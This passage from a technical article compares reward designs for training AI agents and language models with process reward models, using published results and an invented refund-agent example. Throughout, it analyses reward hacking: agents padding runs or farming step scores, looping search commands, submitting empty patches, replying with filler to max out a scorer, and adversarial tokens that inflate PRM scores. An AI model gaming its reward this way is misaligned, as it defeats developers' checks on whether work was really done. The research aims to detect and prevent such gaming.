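Within each round, success rose and then stalled. Choudhury attributes the stall to the agent exploiting the process reward model (PRM) on behaviour outside the PRM's training data, and found that retraining the PRM allowed further progress. Round 3 added only about three more solved tasks out of 134, which Choudhury thinks reflects the limits of a small model. Having the PRM choose among sixteen responses at each turn raised the final agent's success rate to 91.0%, but that gain came from selection at test time rather than from training.

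Stopping a round too late can lower the agent's success rate. In one experiment with a PRM trained on 10,000 runs, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps while the PRM's scores on validation tasks kept rising. Choudhury also trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once the agent began to exploit one of them, but all their scores rose together. The only reliable warning was the success rate, so a developer who wants to know when to retrain still needs an outcome check.

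The jump from 73.9% to 85.8% also came partly from starting round 2 with a better agent, which had reached more of the situations that lead to success. In separate experiments, Choudhury kept the first PRM and changed only how the agent explored. Round 1 then peaked at 82% when half the training situations came from an expert's runs, and at 84% when the prompt told the agent to try different strategies. Wider exploration with the old scorer therefore achieved nearly as much as a second round with a new one.

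A variant called InversePRM learns from an expert's runs without any outcome reward. Its PRM learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. The bad examples include runs from every earlier version of the agent, so a trick from round 1 still counts as a bad example in round 2. The agent's success rate rose from 64.9% to 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two, compared with 91.0% for the expert.

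### Updating the scorer at every training step

A round of several hundred training steps gives an agent time to find and exploit a mistake. In iStar, a method from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, the PRM changes at every training step. It is an implicit PRM, meaning a second language model that never outputs a score. The trainer compares the probability it gives to the agent's action with the probability the agent itself gave:

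sₜ = β × log [π_PRM(aₜ) / π_old(aₜ)]

Here aₜ is the action at step t, π_old is the agent that produced the run, and β is a scaling factor, set to 0.05. If the PRM assigns an action probability 0.4 and the agent assigned it 0.2, the step's score is 0.05 × log 2, or about +0.035. If the two probabilities are swapped, the score is about −0.035.

The outcome check sorts each task's runs into passes and failures, and the PRM trains on pairs with one of each. A run's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, so the logarithm turns the comparison of two whole runs into a difference between two sums of step scores, S₊ for the passing run and S₋ for the failing one. The PRM minimises:

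−log σ(S₊ − S₋)

where σ is the logistic function. The correction is strongest where the scores are most wrong. If C's scores added up to 18.0 and A's to 3.0, the loss would push the two sums in the right direction with almost full force. Once A led by 3, the force would drop to about 5% of that. A page-reading habit that causes failures therefore starts to lose its score as soon as it appears in a group with some successes.

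A padded success gets no such correction. Runs A and B both pass, so they never form a pair that would train the PRM to score the better run, A, higher. Groups in which every attempt fails yield no pairs either.

The agent's credit for a step combines the run's outcome advantage with an advantage for the step itself, which the trainer computes by normalising the scores of all the steps in the group:

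A(aₜ) = A_outcome + α × A_step(aₜ)

Applying this rule to the five refund runs, with α = 1 and the original scores, shows its effect before the PRM has corrected anything. Each page read in C gets −0.84 because the failed outcome outweighs the read's good score, so the rule discourages farming in that run. But each needless read in B, which succeeded, gets +1.20, which strongly encourages padding. The necessary step in A that scored 0.6 gets −1.01, although that run also succeeded.

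In the experiments, padding did not appear. The average number of steps fell while success rose, both in WebShop, where an agent searches a simulated shop for a product that fits a description, and in VisualSokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The table gives success rates, averaged over three seeds, for agents with 7 billion parameters:

| Training method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
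|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcome reward only | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| PRIME, token-level PRM updated online | 81.5% | not applicable |
| GiGPO, step credit without a PRM | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

The gain over outcome-only training is substantial. The lead over GiGPO on WebShop is less certain, since those two results varied by about 3 and 4 points between seeds. GiGPO assigns credit to steps by comparing what different runs did from the same state, so it has no learned scorer for the agent to exploit. PRIME improved as fast as iStar at first but then stagnated and fluctuated sharply, which Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute to scoring every token instead of every action.

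The iStar paper also tests the method on SOTOPIA, where agents pursue social goals in conversation and GPT-4o rates their success from 0 to 10. The paper reports improvements of 14% and 48% on the hard scenarios, but the ratings rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16, or about 2% and 7%.

Even with a scorer this current, the way step scores were combined with the outcome reward affected success. Adding the two before computing advantages gave 81.3% success on WebShop, compared with 89.1% for computing separate advantages and then combining them, and 76.6% for outcome rewards alone, each from one seed. The weight α mattered as much, with success at 79.7% for α = 0.5, 89.1% for 1.0 and 78.1% for 2.0. Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude from the first comparison that credit should be gated by final success to prevent exploitation, but their formula contains no such gate. When half the runs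 in a group fail, a step in a failed run still gets positive credit if its score is more than one standard deviation above the group's average.

The 2026 version no longer claims the stronger protection described in an earlier version of the work, *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presented the step scores as potential-based shaping that cannot change the best policy. Shaping rewards add up to the same constant for every run. Under the theorem, the step scores instead add up to the run's true quality, and only if the PRM has been trained to perfection. The theorem guarantees nothing for an imperfect PRM.

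### The case for leaving step scores out

The best-known argument against learned step scores comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained its reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned mathematics, coding and logic from two rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the right format. Training raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek used no learned reward models of any kind for these tasks, because it had seen such models get hacked in large-scale training and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the pipeline.

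An appendix on failed attempts gives three objections to PRMs in particular:

- it is hard to define a step in general reasoning;
- it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale;
- a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it costs more resources.

According to the appendix, these failures do not show that PRMs cannot work. Two of the objections are weaker for agents. A tool call or a page action is a natural step, and AgentPRM and iStar take their labels from outcomes, so nobody has to judge whether a step is correct. The computation needed for retraining also depends on the method. AgentPRM needs thousands of new runs per round, while iStar reuses the runs that the agent is already training on. iStar reports that this adds little computation compared with producing those runs. Neither point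 addresses the claim that hacking is inevitable.

DeepSeek used learned reward models for qualities such as helpfulness, where it had no outcome check. It restricted those preference rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training because it found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. Stopping early delays reward farming but doesn't prevent it. *DeepSeek-R1* also warns that a model-assigned reward becomes easier to exploit as training goes on.

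### How easily PRMs are fooled

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested that claim in *Reward Under Attack* on two families of open PRMs for mathematics, Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. They first edited existing solutions and measured how much the scores changed. Rewording a solution, or making it longer or shorter, changed the average score by at most 0.04, so the PRMs were not simply rewarding length or style. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Qwen PRM's score by 0.78 on average, but lowered the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM's score by only 0.15. Changing the numbers in the question but not in the solution lowered the scores by 0.85 and 0.45, respectively.

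Results for solutions paired with unrelated questions are harder to interpret. According to the paper's text, Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch and Qwen mostly misses it, but the summary table shows a larger average score drop for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20). Either way, at least one of the two PRMs often gave good scores to solutions that answered the wrong problem.

The researchers then searched for strings of tokens that would raise the score of a flawed solution. Adding 100 tokens raised the score from the smallest Skywork PRM (1.5 billion parameters) from 0.237 to 0.954. The same tokens raised its scores on eight solutions to new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. Many of the added tokens were connecting words such as "therefore" and "thus". The larger Skywork PRM's score rose from 0.287 to at most 0.352, and the Qwen PRM's score fell from 0.658 to 0.437.

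Tiwari and colleagues suggest that Qwen resisted because they scored each solution by its lowest step score, so raising one step's score did not help. A search that ends below its starting point may also be a poor search, and their next experiment supports that explanation.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the 2024 AIME problems, using PRM scores as the only reward and tracking true accuracy. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. Instead of solving the problems, the model answered every one with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so its lowest step score is high. A different PRM showed the same weakness when Cheng and colleagues' models replied "Thank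 you."

To see what the Skywork PRM had been rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, while the untrained model's solutions averaged 0.246. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gained in training, or 43%. In the first experiment, rewording ordinary solutions had barely changed the PRM's scores, but training still produced a style that the PRM overrated.

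These results show that the two PRMs can be exploited, but they are weaker evidence of how much a PRM harms a capable model. AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size, so accuracy had little room to fall, and one problem out of 30 accounts for the whole 3%. The training also included no outcome reward, so it did not test a gate or a cap. With a success gate, the one-sentence reply would earn 0. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining process scores with outcome checks, and running a trial of reinforcement learning against a PRM before relying on it.

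### What retraining leaves in place

Suppose retraining corrects the refund agent's PRM so that a needless page read scores 0.1 instead of 0.9, and all other scores stay the same. This is generous, since a PRM trained on outcomes has no reason to mark down reads in runs that succeed unless it discounts later rewards. With a weight of 0.1, the runs earn:

| Run | Old scorer, plain addition | Retrained scorer, plain addition | Retrained scorer, gate with averaged scores | Outcome reward only |
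|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest success | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.075 | 1 |
| B, padded success | 2.74 | 1.46 | 1.023 | 1 |
| C, page reads, no refund | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| D, honest failure | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| E, fools the outcome check | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1 |

Under plain addition, retraining puts C far below A, but each read still adds 0.01, so 131 reads would put C ahead again. B stays ahead of A throughout. The agent could also switch to another action that the new scorer overrates, and plain addition would reward that action until the scorer was corrected. For example, if re-sorting the list of orders scored 0.9, twenty re-sorts would earn 1.80, the same as the page reads earned before retraining.

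AgentPRM and iStar avoid the worst of this because neither rewards a run with the plain sum of its step scores. AgentPRM compares two responses at the same point, so an extra step adds nothing to an earlier one, and iStar normalises each step's score within the group. Their success therefore supports retraining combined with a careful reward rule. Studies that changed only one of the two found that each matters. *ReCode* and PROGRS got very different results from the same scorer by changing how failed runs were rewarded, while Gadetsky and colleagues kept PURE's reward rule and saw one PRM collapse far sooner than another.

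Dropping step scores prevents the farming in B and C, because the agent has no step scores to collect. It does not remove E or any padding the agent already does. It also discards any information a scorer could give about a run beyond pass or fail. An agent that almost never succeeds learns almost nothing from outcomes alone. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could learn without that information because its starting model already solved some AIME problems. Its developers report that earlier attempts with a 7-billion and a 16-billion-parameter model produced no meaningful improvement on AIME.

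Gates and caps keep part of the feedback that this approach discards. With a gate, the scores can still rank successes against each other, and with a cap, they can also rank failures. The value of this feedback seems to depend on the scorer and the task, since process scores clearly helped in *ReCode* and iStar but added little under Gao and colleagues' caps.

A developer can also gate a scorer that keeps learning. In the refund example, a gate with averaged scores ranked B above A under the old scorer. Retraining reverses that order by removing the reward for padding, and the gate keeps C from earning anything while the scorer is still wrong. To remove the reward for padding, the developer has to train the scorer to distinguish successful runs without padding from successful runs with it, which cannot be done with pairs of passing and failing runs.

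## What to reward when every attempt fails

On a task that the refund agent never completes, a success gate leaves it with nothing to learn from, as Verma warned.

Some researchers loosen the gate so that step scores count before the task succeeds. Others reverse it and use step scores only when every attempt has failed. A developer can also keep the strict gate and try to produce a first success by other means.

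### How often a group contains no success

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. At a 5% success rate, every attempt fails in about two-thirds of groups of eight (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66).

| Success rate | Groups of 8 with no success | Groups of 16 with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
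| 1% | 92% | 85% |

Larger groups help less as tasks get harder. At a success rate of 1%, a trainer would need 69 runs per task to bring the share of groups in which every run fails below half. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to decide which problems suit GRPO. Between success rates of 20% and 80%, at least 83.2% of groups contain both a pass and a failure.

The table assumes every task is equally hard, which gives the fewest groups with no success for a given average success rate. An agent that always solves 5% of its tasks and never solves the others still averages 5%, but 95% of its groups contain no success.

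Real problem sets are uneven in this way. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports the share of problems on which every sampled solution was wrong. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it was 45.6% on MATH and 82.9% on the harder DAPO-MATH. One epoch of GRPO lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%, and a 7-billion-parameter model did little better, at 39.3% and 77.5%. After GRPO, the smaller model solved about 40% of the problems in MATH-500. If it had a 40% chance of solving every problem, fewer than 2% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success.

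Long tasks make a first success even rarer. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, analyse an agent that must choose the right action at every step of a chain, with no spare turns. If the chain has ten steps and the agent chooses correctly 30% of the time at each step, it succeeds about six times in a million. By their formula, it would need about 21,000 groups of eight attempts to see one success, unless learning on other tasks improved it first.

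The failures in such groups can differ greatly. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes eight failed attempts at one problem by an agent that could run code. Four used their whole token budget without running any code, and a fifth ran out after one failed call. The other three used all eight turns and settled on a program with a flaw in its logic. A developer would probably prefer those three, but outcome-only GRPO gives all eight an advantage of 0.

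### A looser gate for a software agent

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in code repositories, with at most 15 turns per task. Their method, Gated Reward Accumulation, counts step rewards only if the outcome reward reaches a threshold. The outcome reward has four levels:

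- −2 if the agent never submits a patch;
- −1 if it submits an empty patch;
- 0 if its patch fails the tests;
- 10 if its patch passes.

Fixed rules set the step rewards, so the agent has no learned scorer to exploit. A turn earns 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.1 for a tool call that runs, and up to 0.2 for the choice of tool. A perfect turn earns 0.4, and 15 of them earn 6.0.

The researchers set the threshold at 0, but their description of the rule is inconsistent. According to the prose, a run loses its step rewards if its patch is missing or empty. The inequality in the paper also removes them when the outcome reward equals the threshold, which would include a real patch that fails the tests. The difference matters, as these rewards for five invented runs show:

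| Run | Plain addition | Gate, by the prose | Gate, by the inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for 15 turns, never submits | 4.0 | −2 | −2 |
| Submits an empty patch at turn 5 | 1.0 | −1 | −1 |
| Submits a failing patch at turn 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Searches, then submits a pointless edit at turn 15 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Submits a working patch at turn 5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The prose is probably right. Under the inequality, even solved tasks would get no step rewards at a threshold of 10, which contradicts the paper's description of that setting. Step rewards also rose throughout gated training, which would be very unlikely if only solved tasks received them.

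Under plain addition, an agent that searches until its turns run out earns more than one that submits a failing patch before turn 10. Training had the effect that these numbers suggest. The agent repeated the search command grep until it reached the turn limit, and it almost stopped submitting. The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues:

| Agent | Submitted a patch | Changed the code before submitting | Solved the task |
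|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Plain addition, step 100 | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gate, step 25 | 67.0% | 23.8% | 0.2% |
| Gate, step 75 | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gate, step 100 | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

The gate stopped the collapse, but the agent still solved only one task in 500 (0.2%), the same as before training. Most of the extra submissions were empty patches, which rose from 28.0% of runs before training to 71.4% at step 75. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, submitted less often in the same environment (75.2%) but solved 16.4% of the tasks.

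The four outcome levels explain the empty patches better than the step rewards do. Suppose seven runs in a group never submit and one submits an empty patch. With the gate, the seven runs each earn −2 and the empty patch earns −1. GRPO scales up this small difference, giving the empty patch an advantage of +2.65.

Sun and colleagues also compared four thresholds. At −2, every run keeps its step rewards, and the agent stopped submitting after 75 training steps. At 10, only runs that solve the task keep them, which makes the rule a strict success gate. Submissions and code changes still increased at 10, but more slowly than at −1, where any run that submits keeps its step rewards. The researchers conclude that step rewards can help on long tasks. That may be true of learning to submit, but they report no solve rates for this comparison. The progress at 10 must have come almost entirely from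 the outcome levels, since the agent solved almost no tasks.

A looser gate therefore moves the target from collecting steps to meeting the gate's condition. If the condition is easy to meet without doing the task, the agent can meet it and go on collecting step rewards as before. In the table of invented runs, the failure with the highest reward under the prose version makes 14 searches and a pointless edit. If the refund agent's step scores counted whenever it submitted a refund form, valid or not, the agent in run C could submit a blank form as its last step and again receive at least 1.80, more than it receives in run A, an honest success.

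### Step scores only when every run fails

VeriGate applies the opposite rule, using the PRM's scores only when every solution in a group is wrong. If a group contains both correct and incorrect solutions, it uses ordinary GRPO on the outcome reward. If every solution is correct, it does nothing.

In an all-failed group, each step first gets sum-form credit:

cⱼ = sⱼ + sⱼ₊₁ + … + s_T

The trainer then normalises these sums over every step of every run in the group:

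Aⱼ = (cⱼ − mean(c)) / std(c)

Agrawal and colleagues argue that a step deserves credit for the quality of what follows it, and that summing scores evens out errors in individual ones. The reverse gate also removes any reward for padding a success, because runs A and B get the same outcome reward and PRM scores aren't used in any group that contains either run. A strict success gate has the opposite effect, blocking farming in C but allowing it in B.

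The experiments used mathematics problems and an existing PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The paper reports average improvements over GRPO of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model. These figures appear to be averages of relative gains, which give small test sets a large influence. For the larger model, most of the 12% comes from the 2024 AIME, where accuracy rose from two problems out of 30 (6.67%) to three (10.00%). Averaging the accuracies instead gives gains of 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger.

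The ablations on the smaller model are more informative. The averages below, over six benchmarks, come from the accuracies in the paper:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, outcome only | 26.6% |
| Product of PRM scores, all groups | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM scores, all-failed groups only | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate without the sum over later steps | 25.3% |
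| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Restricting the PRM to groups where every attempt failed mattered far more than how credit was assigned. The restriction raised accuracy with the product reward by almost 17 points. Summing over later steps added 2.5 points, with the largest gain on AMC, which appears to have only 83 problems. Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, came within 1.2 points of VeriGate and beat it on MATH-500.

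The PRM is also least reliable where VeriGate uses it. Its scores separated correct solutions from incorrect ones fairly well on MATH-500, but much less well on DAPO-MATH, where every attempt fails in most groups. Many correct DAPO-MATH solutions scored low.

To measure reward hacking, the researchers trained on problems that the model still failed on every attempt after an epoch of GRPO. The model trained on the product of PRM scores averaged 0.51 from that PRM but 0.03 from a second one, Math-Shepherd. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so it seems to have exploited its PRM less. This comparison is weak evidence for the gate, because every attempt failed in nearly every group and the PRM was almost always in use. It is better evidence for VeriGate's way of assigning credit.

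On these problems, only 1.6% of answers were correct with VeriGate and 1.7% with the product reward. Agrawal and colleagues take the higher Math-Shepherd score as a sign of better reasoning, but that score also comes from a learned model. They also claim that VeriGate reduces the share of problems with no correct solution faster than GRPO does, but the graph they cite instead shows how many responses received high PRM scores.

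### Runs C and D under VeriGate

The VeriGate paper proves that certain changes in the PRM's scores do not affect training. If a bias in the PRM's scoring turns every future sum c in a group into a × c + b, with the same positive a and the same b for every step, the advantages stay the same, as they do in ordinary GRPO when all the rewards in a group shift or scale together.

This rules out a gain from habits that raise every future sum equally, but not from a habit that only some runs have, or even from one that raises every step's score equally. If each step scores 0.1 more, the longer run gains an advantage. The sum at the start of C rises by 2.0, because C has twenty steps, while the sum at the start of D rises by only 0.4.

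Run C and run D, the honest failure, can form an all-failed group of two. The advantages below are a calculation from VeriGate's formula, not a result from its experiments:

| Step | Sum of this and later scores | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| C, step 1 | 18.0 | +1.75 |
| C, step 12 | 8.1 | +0.01 |
| C, step 13 | 7.2 | −0.15 |
| C, step 20 | 0.9 | −1.26 |
| D, step 1 | 2.2 | −1.03 |
| D, step 2 | 1.4 | −1.17 |
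| D, step 3 | 0.8 | −1.28 |
| D, step 4 | 0.1 | −1.40 |

All four of D's steps get a negative advantage, including the three sensible ones. C's first twelve page reads get a positive advantage, but its last eight do not because few scores remain to be added by then. In a longer run of forty reads, the first 22 would get a positive advantage.

A better scorer would only partly solve this. Suppose retraining lowers the score of a needless read from 0.9 to 0.1. D's first two steps then get a positive advantage, but so do C's first ten reads, because twenty scores of 0.1 still add up to 2.0. This happens partly because the scores are summed first. *DeepSeekMath* subtracts the group's average score before summing, so with the retrained scorer every needless read would count against the run. That order would not help with the original scorer, because 0.9 is above the average.

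In the mathematics experiments, the agent had limited room for this kind of padding, since the smaller model could write at most 512 tokens per solution. The PRM did overrate length, though. When the model was trained on the product of PRM scores, the wrong answers that the PRM rated highly were generally longer and had more steps. The paper does not compare the length of VeriGate's solutions with GRPO's.

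Once a group contains a success, VeriGate returns to the outcome reward, which discourages C. The harm from page reading therefore depends on how often every attempt in a group fails, and page reading can itself make failure more common. If the habit lowered the success rate from 5% to 1%, the share of all-failed groups of eight would rise from 66% to 92%, and more of the training would rely on the PRM.

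### Ranking failures without a PRM

CovGPO, the method from Yang, Cai and colleagues, also acts only in all-failed groups, but it uses a simple count instead of a PRM. A run's score is the share of its steps that lead to an observation the agent has not already seen in that run. The trainer normalises the scores within the group before multiplying them by 0.3, so the normalisation does not cancel the weight.

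In a group with one C run and three D runs, C scores 0.05 if it opens one page and rereads it nineteen times, and each D run scores 1 if every step brings up something new. C then gets an advantage of −0.52 and each D run gets +0.17, so repeating an action is no longer rewarded. But C can still farm the reward by browsing aimlessly. If it opens twenty different pages, it also scores 1, and it would beat a D run that wasted one step.

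In experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter agents, CovGPO raised GiGPO's success rate from 86.7% to 92.2% on ALFWorld's household tasks and from 65.0% to 72.4% in WebShop's simulated shop. It raised plain GRPO's rate on ALFWorld only from 72.8% to 74.5%, which is within the variation between training runs. The gate mattered, as it did with VeriGate, because GRPO's result fell to 68.3% when the score was used in every group instead of only in all-failed ones.

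Giving all-failed groups an arbitrary ranking lowered success. GiGPO reached 86.7% on ALFWorld when it learned nothing from these groups, but only 83.6% with random scores and 78.1% when the researchers shuffled the scores among the runs. The weight also needs to be chosen carefully. The paper calls 0.3 a robust default, but success was 78.3% at 0.5.

A higher score does not reliably mean that a failed run came closer to success. The researchers paired failed runs from the same tasks and let the agent continue each one for 25 more steps. Across 246 pairs, 11 of the higher-scoring runs (4.47%) and 8 of the lower-scoring runs (3.25%) then succeeded. The researchers therefore present the score as a way to make the agent explore, not as a measure of progress.

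Another option is to never reward a failed run. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) proposes NAPO, which gives the runs in an all-failed group negative advantages of different sizes. Run C could not get a positive advantage however many pages it read, but run D's sensible steps would become less likely along with its mistake. NAPO solved more problems than GRPO in the first 50 training steps and about as many later.

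### Producing a first success

All these methods face the same difficulty. A step value based on actual success is hard to exploit, but it provides no signal until some run succeeds. Ranking failures before then requires measuring something other than success, and the agent can learn to produce that instead of completing the task.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) shows that success-based step values can fail completely. Prakash and Buvanesh asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, a task it never solved. VinePPO, which values a step by how much it raises the success rate of sampled continuations, gave every step a value of zero. A method that rewards varied answers also failed.

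Prakash and Buvanesh also valued steps by how successfully a stronger model, called a prover, continued from each point. Two provers that solved the task about 65% and 85% of the time gave non-zero values to at least half of the steps. The trained model still never solved the task and often ended up repeating characters until it ran out of space. They suspect that the provers worked too differently from the model being trained.

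When half the training problems were easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the harder graphs from outcome rewards alone. Much easier graphs did not help. With only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, and with very short branches it learned to look up the answer without searching. Training on a mixture of all the difficulty levels also worked, so a developer may not need to know in advance which level is right.

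The evidence comes from one artificial task, and the method needs easier problems that the model can sometimes solve. VeriGate's results offer some support from ordinary mathematics. When Agrawal and colleagues trained only on the MATH problems that the model had always failed, GRPO averaged 14.9% over six benchmarks and VeriGate averaged 24.7%. GRPO on a full training set reached 24.8% without a PRM. Including easier problems may therefore have helped about as much as the step scores did, though the comparison is rough because the two training sets differ in size as well as difficulty.

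A warm start gives the agent successful runs to imitate before reinforcement learning begins. Hou, Liu and colleagues tested this in *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) on SWE-bench Verified and BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions that require many searches. A model with 122 billion parameters attempted each of 3,200 training tasks, and smaller agents imitated the attempts that passed the outcome check.

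| Training | Qwen3-8B, SWE-bench | Qwen3-8B, BrowseComp | Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench | Qwen3.5-9B, BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 11.2% | 16.4% | 53.2% | 42.5% |
| GRPO only | 15.9% | 20.2% | 58.4% | 46.2% |
| Imitation only | 21.5% | 24.2% | 57.9% | 48.2% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 24.4% | 26.7% | 59.9% | 49.4% |
| SPLICE | 25.7% | 29.3% | 61.2% | 50.7% |

The warm start helped most where the agent rarely succeeded. On SWE-bench, it added 8.5 points to GRPO for the agent that began at 11.2% and only 1.5 points for the one that began at 53.2%.

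A warm start does not guarantee success. Sun and colleagues' software agent was first trained to imitate about 3,000 runs by DeepSeek-V3, but it still solved only one task in 500. Most of those runs probably failed, because DeepSeek-V3 seldom solved such tasks, and the agent was also much smaller than the ones in the table.

SPLICE, Hou and colleagues' method, provides help only during training and only in groups where every attempt failed. The larger model picks a point in a failed run and writes three alternative segments from there. The agent then tries to finish the task three times after each segment. A segment is kept for imitation only if at least one of those attempts passes the outcome check, and segments that lead to more passes get more weight. Of the software tasks that the agent had initially failed, it later solved 18.9% with SPLICE, compared with 8.1% with GRPO.

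For the refund agent, twenty page reads would earn nothing under SPLICE unless a refund followed. A useless segment can still pass by luck. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time from the chosen point, three attempts produce at least one success 14% of the time, regardless of what the segment contributed. More attempts would give a better estimate of each segment's value but would take more compute.

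Partial credit rewards verified progress toward the goal. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026), the trainer samples four candidate actions at each point, scores them with a reliable oracle, and continues from the best one. Few real tasks have such an oracle, but a program can often check milestones. The refund agent might earn 0.1 the first time it opens the right order and 0.2 the first time it enters the correct amount. C could then earn at most 0.1 by reading pages, while an honest attempt that entered the correct amount but still failed would earn 0.3.

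Submitting a patch is a poor milestone, as the empty patches in Sun and colleagues' work show. Every successful run has to submit one, but an agent can do so with almost no progress on the bug. Entering the correct refund amount is a better milestone because the agent must first find the order and read it.

A developer can also run more attempts. Yang, Cai and colleagues tested a version of DAPO that keeps sampling until the runs in a group have different rewards. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent reached 84.9% on ALFWorld, about ten points above GRPO with CovGPO. The extra sampling took 10.5 hours for that agent and 43.6 hours for a 7-billion-parameter agent. Sampling more works only if the agent sometimes succeeds. On the ten-branch graphs, it would probably have produced only more failures.

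Easier tasks are the simplest of these options when a developer can adjust the difficulty, because they need neither a stronger model nor a new reward. The refund agent could start some tasks with the right order already open. It should also practise finding orders, or it may learn only to fill in the form, much as the graph model learned to check two branches and stop. If the task is too hard to simplify but a stronger model can supply successful runs, a warm start is the better choice. Milestones suit tasks where a program can check real progress but no model can yet finish the work.

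## Whether results from mathematics hold for web and tool-use agents

Gao and colleagues tested Clip and Delta on mathematics problems, and Cheng and colleagues also did most of their work on min-form credit in mathematics. A wrong step usually spoils a mathematical solution, but an agent that searches for the wrong customer can search again.

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentPRM* that an agent's steps are not simply right or wrong. (Their method is separate from Choudhury's of the same name.) A web agent that clicks the wrong button can go back. A step that looks like a detour may also be necessary, as when an agent has to leave a page and log in before it can post a comment there.

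Tool calls also have effects outside the run. Paying a refund to the wrong customer costs money, and even a harmless search takes time and may carry a fee. Agent runs can be long, and *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that credit assignment gets harder as runs get longer.

Reward farming is also harder to detect in agents than in mathematics. A better PRM could learn to recognise the filler in Gao and colleagues' mathematical solutions, but an agent's needless steps look like useful ones.

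### A failed search that the agent corrects

Suppose the refund agent opens the order list, searches for a misspelled name and finds nothing, searches again with the right spelling, and issues the refund. The PRM scores these steps 0.8, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9. Call this run F. It passes the outcome check, as run A does, but its lowest score is 0.1 and A's is 0.6. With a weight of 0.1 on the step scores everywhere except in the last row, the two runs earn:

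| Rule | Run A | Run F |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| Gate, averaged scores | 1.075 | 1.0625 |
| Clip | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Delta | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Outcome reward plus lowest score | 1.6 | 1.1 |

F scores 0.5 below A under the minimum, but only 0.0125 below under the gate. Part of the difference comes from the weight of 0.1, which would reduce the minimum's gap to 0.05. The rest comes from averaging, which spreads one bad score over the whole run. In an eighty-step run, the same failed search would lower the gated reward by less than 0.001, but would lower the minimum by as much as in a four-step run.

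Min-form credit also gives the correction nothing. After subtracting 0.5 from each score, as for run D, the credits are:

| Step of run F | Score | Sum-form credit | Min-form credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the order list | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Searches for the wrong name | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Searches for the right name | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Issues the refund | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The sensible first step gets the same penalty as the failed search. Adding the outcome reward raises all four credits by 1, so the first two steps still get less credit than the last two.

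A developer may well want the agent to prefer run A, which has no wasted search. But this preference is harmful when an agent that doesn't search has to guess. Suppose a customer's message fits several orders. One agent picks an order without checking, and its runs score like run A whether or not the choice is right. Another agent always searches and finds the right order, but half of its runs contain a failed search and look like run F.

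When the reward is the outcome reward plus the lowest score, the searching agent earns 1.35 on average and the guessing agent earns 0.6 plus its success rate, so guessing earns more if it succeeds over 75% of the time. Multiplying the lowest score by 0.1 raises that threshold to 97.5%, and a gate with averaged scores raises it to 99.4%.

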